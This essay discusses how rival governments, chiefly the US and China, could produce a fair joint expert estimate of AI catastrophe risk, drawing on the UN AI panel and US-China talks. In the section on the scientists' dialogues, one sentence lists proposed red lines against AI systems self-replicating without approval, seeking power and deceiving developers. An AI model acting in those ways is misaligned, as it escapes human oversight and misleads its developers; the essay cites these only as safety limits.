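David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that science is more likely to lead to action when it is salient, credible and legitimate. *From regional climate models to usable information* sets out their definitions. Information is salient if it is relevant to decision-makers, and credible if it meets scientific standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is legitimate if its producers were fair and unbiased, and considered the values, interests and concerns of everyone with a stake.

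Credibility is the nearest a government can get to judging accuracy here, since nobody can compare a probability of AI catastrophe with the truth.

An estimate can easily be fair, accurate or relevant to a decision without being all three. If American and Chinese officials together chose a number at random, neither side could call the procedure unfair, but the number would be worthless. A secret estimate by excellent American specialists might be close to the truth, but Chinese officials would have no reason to believe it. A fair and careful estimate for the year 2100 might be no help to a minister setting next year's budget. An estimate has to be good enough in all three respects to be usable, so extra rigour can't make up for a procedure that one side considers rigged.

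Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations uses a broader idea of political legitimacy. He writes that governments grant it to institutions they see as responsive to their priorities, representative of different countries and alert to political circumstances. By that standard, a panel could gain legitimacy by telling governments what they want to hear. Fair procedure is a better goal for organisers, because they can promise every government equal treatment but not a result it will like.

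### Six conditions for a fair procedure

The case for a carefully designed joint exercise rests on six conditions:

1. Every government has a say in choosing the experts.
2. No government can move the result on its own.
3. Experts can answer without fear of their state or employer.
4. The organisers fix the questions, the seed questions and the combination rule before anyone sees an answer.
5. Each government can recompute the result.
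6. The governments share the cost, or a neutral body pays.

If all six conditions hold, a government that dislikes the estimate can't point to anything in the procedure that favoured its rival. It would have to reject the estimate simply for being unwelcome, which is awkward after agreeing to the rules. On this argument, governments will usually accept the result, but each condition is open to objection, and so is the conclusion.

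No government will trust a panel that its rival picked, but experts picked by their own government may behave like delegates, as they did in 1958. Drawing lots would weaken the link between the experts and their governments. Suppose each government lists 30 qualified people, the other government strikes out six, and the organisers draw 12 of the remaining 24. If five of those 24 privately disagree with their government's line, the draw has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. A government could still list only loyal people, but it would have to find 30 with respectable scientific records, which is harder than finding 12.

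When only two governments take part, it is hard to stop either one from moving the result. Suppose each panel's honest answers average 8%, and a linear pool gives each country half the weight. If one government orders its experts to answer 0%, the joint estimate falls to 4%. If it orders them to answer 50%, the estimate rises to 29%. Using the median isn't much safer when each country has the same number of experts, because half the answers are enough to shift it.

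Adding experts from other countries would help. With 12 from each rival and 12 from elsewhere, a government that controlled all its own experts could push the median of the 36 answers no further than the lower or upper quartile of the other 24. But if the rivals' experts disagreed, the outsiders' answers would largely determine the median, and Beijing would not accept a dozen experts from American allies. Publishing each country's results separately would be a simpler protection, because a government that instructed its experts would distort only its own panel's figure.

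Organisers can protect experts from reprisals by making participation public and keeping the answers secret. Saeri and colleagues did roughly this in their Delphi study. Many panellists are named as authors or in the acknowledgements, others chose to remain anonymous, and the published data do not show who gave which answer. But a state can enforce obedience without knowing individual answers. If a ministry tells its experts to stay below 1% and their average comes out at 15%, it knows that several disobeyed and may blame them all. Organisers could ask both governments to promise in writing not to give instructions, and ask employers to waive any confidentiality clause that would penalise experts for giving an honest probability. A determined government or company could still break its promise, but a leaked instruction would at least be a clear violation.

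Organisers who fix the rules early can't choose a formula to suit the answers. They can prove that they kept to the rules by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash would also let them commit to the seed question answers they already know without revealing them. Governments will still argue for whichever formula they expect to favour them, but before the answers are in, they may guess wrongly and argue for one that hurts them. AI may also change so much between the signing and the answers that a question stops making sense. The rules could allow amendments that both sides accept, provided the organisers publish the old version too.

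Recomputing a linear pool takes only the answers, the weights and a calculator. Doing so would catch an error or a falsified total, but it would not show whether the answers were sincere. Each government could also recompute the pool with weights it preferred and announce a different number. This would do limited harm, since anyone could see which change in the weights had produced the difference.

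From the Chinese government's perspective, the main weakness of existing AI elicitations is their funding. An American foundation and an Australian bank supported three of the main ones, and none of the large probability studies appears to have had a Chinese funder or lead organiser. This gives Chinese officials an easy reason to ignore the estimates, even though it does not make them wrong.

United Nations funding would not necessarily solve the problem either. Oweke describes UN bodies that compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to widen their mandates. If the two governments share the cost, the charge of bias is no longer persuasive, but either government can stop paying if it dislikes the early results. Both should therefore pay their full shares before the experts meet.

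### Where the conditions collide

Letting a government nominate the experts is the easiest way to win its acceptance, but it also easily compromises their independence. Negotiators faced this problem when they designed the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to be more involved in nominations and to help guide the panel's administration, while the richer countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence.

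In the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. But an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years and an IPBES assessment about three, and an estimate of AI risk would be obsolete by then. A joint elicitation could borrow only the first step, having governments agree on the questions. It would not need line-by-line approval, since a table of probabilities leaves little wording to negotiate.

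Keeping answers anonymous makes it impossible to prove that an official didn't fill in an expert's form for her. Organisers could give each expert a random code and publish the codes beside the answers, so that she could check that hers was there. But her ministry could then demand the code and look up her answer. Designers of electronic voting systems face the same problem, which is one reason voters still use booths. An expert could answer alone in a supervised room, confirm her entry on the screen and leave without any record of it.

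Small panels also make it harder to keep experts' answers confidential. If the organisers published 12 unsigned answers from one country and all 12 were below 1%, everyone would know that each expert on that panel had answered below 1%. Publishing only each panel's average and quartiles would reveal less, although not when the answers are that uniform. It would also prevent the governments from recomputing the averages. A workable compromise is to have an auditor from a third country check the averages against the original answers. The governments would then have to trust the auditor but not each other, and they could calculate the joint figure from the two published averages.

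Performance weights favour accuracy over giving each country an equal say. Suppose the American panel averages 4% and the Chinese panel 12%, and the Americans get 96% of the weight based on their answers to the seed questions. The joint estimate is then 4.3%, and the Chinese government might well object that its experts had almost no influence. If the organisers gave each country half the weight, the estimate would be 8%. They could still use performance weights within each panel, but a badly calibrated panel would have as much influence as a good one.

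Giving each government's experts half the total weight seems better for rivals than weighting experts by performance. Performance weights have a modest advantage that may not extend to estimates of catastrophe, and a government would predictably object if they left it with almost no influence.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all six conditions and still expect governments to reject an unwelcome estimate. On this view, states care about what the estimate would oblige them to do, and they find complaints about procedure afterwards as excuses. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explaining in September 2026 why the United States would not slow down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter, an argument that does not obviously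 depend on the probability of catastrophe.

The reasoning can hold even if both sides believe the estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each country would lose 100 units in a catastrophe and 10 units by falling behind. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 8% if one holds back and 2% if both do. A country that holds back alone reduces its expected loss from catastrophe from 10 units to 8, but loses 10 by falling behind. If all three risks were twice as high, holding back alone would reduce that expected loss by 4 units, which is still less than the 10 lost by falling behind. Doubling the estimate therefore changes neither country's decision to race.

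In the same example, however, if both countries hold back, each cuts its expected loss by 8 and neither falls behind. If inspections to enforce such a deal cost each country 3, the deal is worth making at these risks. If all the risks were a tenth as high, it would cut each country's expected loss by only 0.8 and would not be worth making. The estimate can therefore help a government decide whether to negotiate, even though it is useless to one acting alone. This suggests that the best time to commission an estimate is when both governments are at least considering an agreement.

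People within a government also disagree with each other. A finance ministry, a legislature or an air force may use an estimate that the head of government would rather ignore, and a fair procedure makes it harder for opponents to dismiss them as having fallen for foreign propaganda. This is a weaker claim than the argument for the six conditions was meant to prove. The sceptic is probably right about a government that has already made up its mind. Procedure matters most when a government is undecided or its officials disagree.

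### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, is the closest thing to a test of whether rival governments would accept a joint estimate of AI risk. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The list published by IISD, a Canadian institute that follows UN negotiations, includes two people from the United States and others from Russia, Iran, Israel and many smaller countries.

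Guterres needed the Assembly's approval, and the United States insisted on a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly has 193 members, according to Newsday, so 72 are missing from the count.

Two countries explained their objections. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Better selection rules could have addressed that concern. The American representative invoked sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Including two Americans on the list did not satisfy her government, which objected to the UN doing the job at all.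 Even with perfect selection rules, a joint exercise would fail in the same way if one government rejected the institution in charge. This is a good reason for the United States and China to set one up directly.

Other governments made their support conditional. In a joint statement, the European Union's members and several other countries called the panel's scientific excellence and independence essential to its legitimacy. Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China wanted the panel to prioritize building countries' AI capacity and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

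Britain's request addressed a real gap. Oweke reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution, which did not set out how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member states decides such rules. The UN panel therefore began work without meeting the condition that organisers fix the rules first. Oweke also doubts that the panel can avoid company influence, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

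The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said in a statement that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In September, the panel published an advance, unedited version of its brief on the Hugging Face breach in time for a gathering of world leaders. Such briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to Oweke. The next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

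The preliminary report was accused of bias despite its neutral wording. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which he considers political because it makes human responsibility harder to see. The organisers of an elicitation would face the same dispute when wording their question. If a company knowingly releases a dangerous model and a million people die, some experts would call that an AI catastrophe and others a corporate crime. The question would have to specify that such an event counts under either description.

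The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it could run its own elicitation only under a broad reading of that mandate. It could more easily review the design of someone else's. But its endorsement would have little influence on the US government, which opposed the panel's creation.

### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, by contrast, do not include governments. Since October 2023 they have brought together senior scientists from China and the West, among them Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The first meeting was at Ditchley Park in England, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others concerned seeking power,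 helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers.

The dialogues are good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists can discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners and sign joint statements about it. They are much weaker evidence of how likely the participants think a catastrophe is. Two people can agree that AI must never copy itself without permission even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 30%, and a joint statement would not show that difference. The participants also sign in public, whereas an elicitation needs people to answer in private. Governments did not choose the participants, so they don't have to defend what the participants sign.

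They could still help organise a joint exercise. Each knows which of the other country's scientists are respected at home, and several have worked together for years. They would be less suitable as panellists because they have already taken a public position on the danger.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Official contact between the US and China on AI has grown quickly. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. They held the first session in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under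 human control’*, 2026).

When the two sides then announced their regular dialogue, they gave it different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American one refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue". This difference is tolerable in diplomacy but would be a serious fault in an elicitation, because an expert asked about catastrophe from "super intelligence" may imagine a far more powerful machine than an expert asked about "AI" would.

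*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November about the dialogue's purpose, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Abiri proposed a similar topic in a Caixin commentary two weeks later. Such an exchange could also help a joint estimate, because experts from both countries need to read the same evidence, and results from tests that both governments understand would be an obvious start.

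Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that competition between the countries would not affect this agreement. Neither leader had to accept any figure for the risk. Such rules may be easier to negotiate than probabilities, and a government might reasonably ask why it needs a joint estimate if it can get the rules without one. That depends on how much the rules require it to give up. Keeping a human in charge of a missile launch requires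 little, but limiting the size of AI models would require a lot, and nobody can tell whether that is justified without some idea of the risk.

Relations remain tense. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chow reports that former American officials have defended the dialogue partly because it offers insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. Because that argument is public, it gives Chinese officials a reason to send experts who know little or will say little.

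Holding the first session within the trade talks could also make the risk estimate subject to bargaining. If the same officials negotiate over tariffs, chips and AI, one side could offer to accept an uncomfortable estimate in return for a concession on something else. A joint elicitation would be safer under a separate agreement, with a publication date that trade negotiators could not change.

### An illustrative two-panel protocol

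In one hypothetical design, which no government has proposed, separate American and Chinese panels answer the same questions in the same weeks.

1. **Terms.** The two governments define the event in English and Chinese: AI systems, or people using them, cause more than a million deaths within 12 months, at some time before the end of 2031. They promise not to instruct the experts, and each pays half the cost in advance.
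2. **Experts.** Each government lists 30 people who meet agreed criteria. The other strikes out six, and the organisers draw 12 of the remaining 24 by lot and publish their names.
3. **Organisers.** An American and a Chinese research institute run the exercise together. An auditor from a country that both governments accept keeps the answers.
4. **Rules.** The institutes choose 12 seed questions, four American, four Chinese and four international. They use them to report how well calibrated each panel is, and give every expert equal weight within a panel and each panel half the weight in a linear pool. Before the experts answer, the institutes publish these rules and a hash of the seed questions.
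5. **Estimates.** All the experts read the same dossier. Each panel works in two separate groups of six, whose members estimate privately and then discuss their reasons. The panels exchange unsigned summaries of those reasons, and every expert makes a final estimate alone in a supervised room.
6. **Publication.** On a date fixed in the terms, the auditor releases each panel's average, median and quartiles, together with the joint figure. Neither government can edit or delay the release, but each may attach a comment. The estimate expires after a year, or sooner if both institutes agree that new evidence has overtaken it.

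If the American panel averaged 4% and the Chinese panel 12%, the published joint estimate would be their average, 8%, which either government could easily check. Either government could still cheat by briefing all its candidates before the draw. The most likely sign of this would be a panel whose upper and lower quartiles were almost the same, because researchers within a single country normally disagree on this question by a factor of ten or more.
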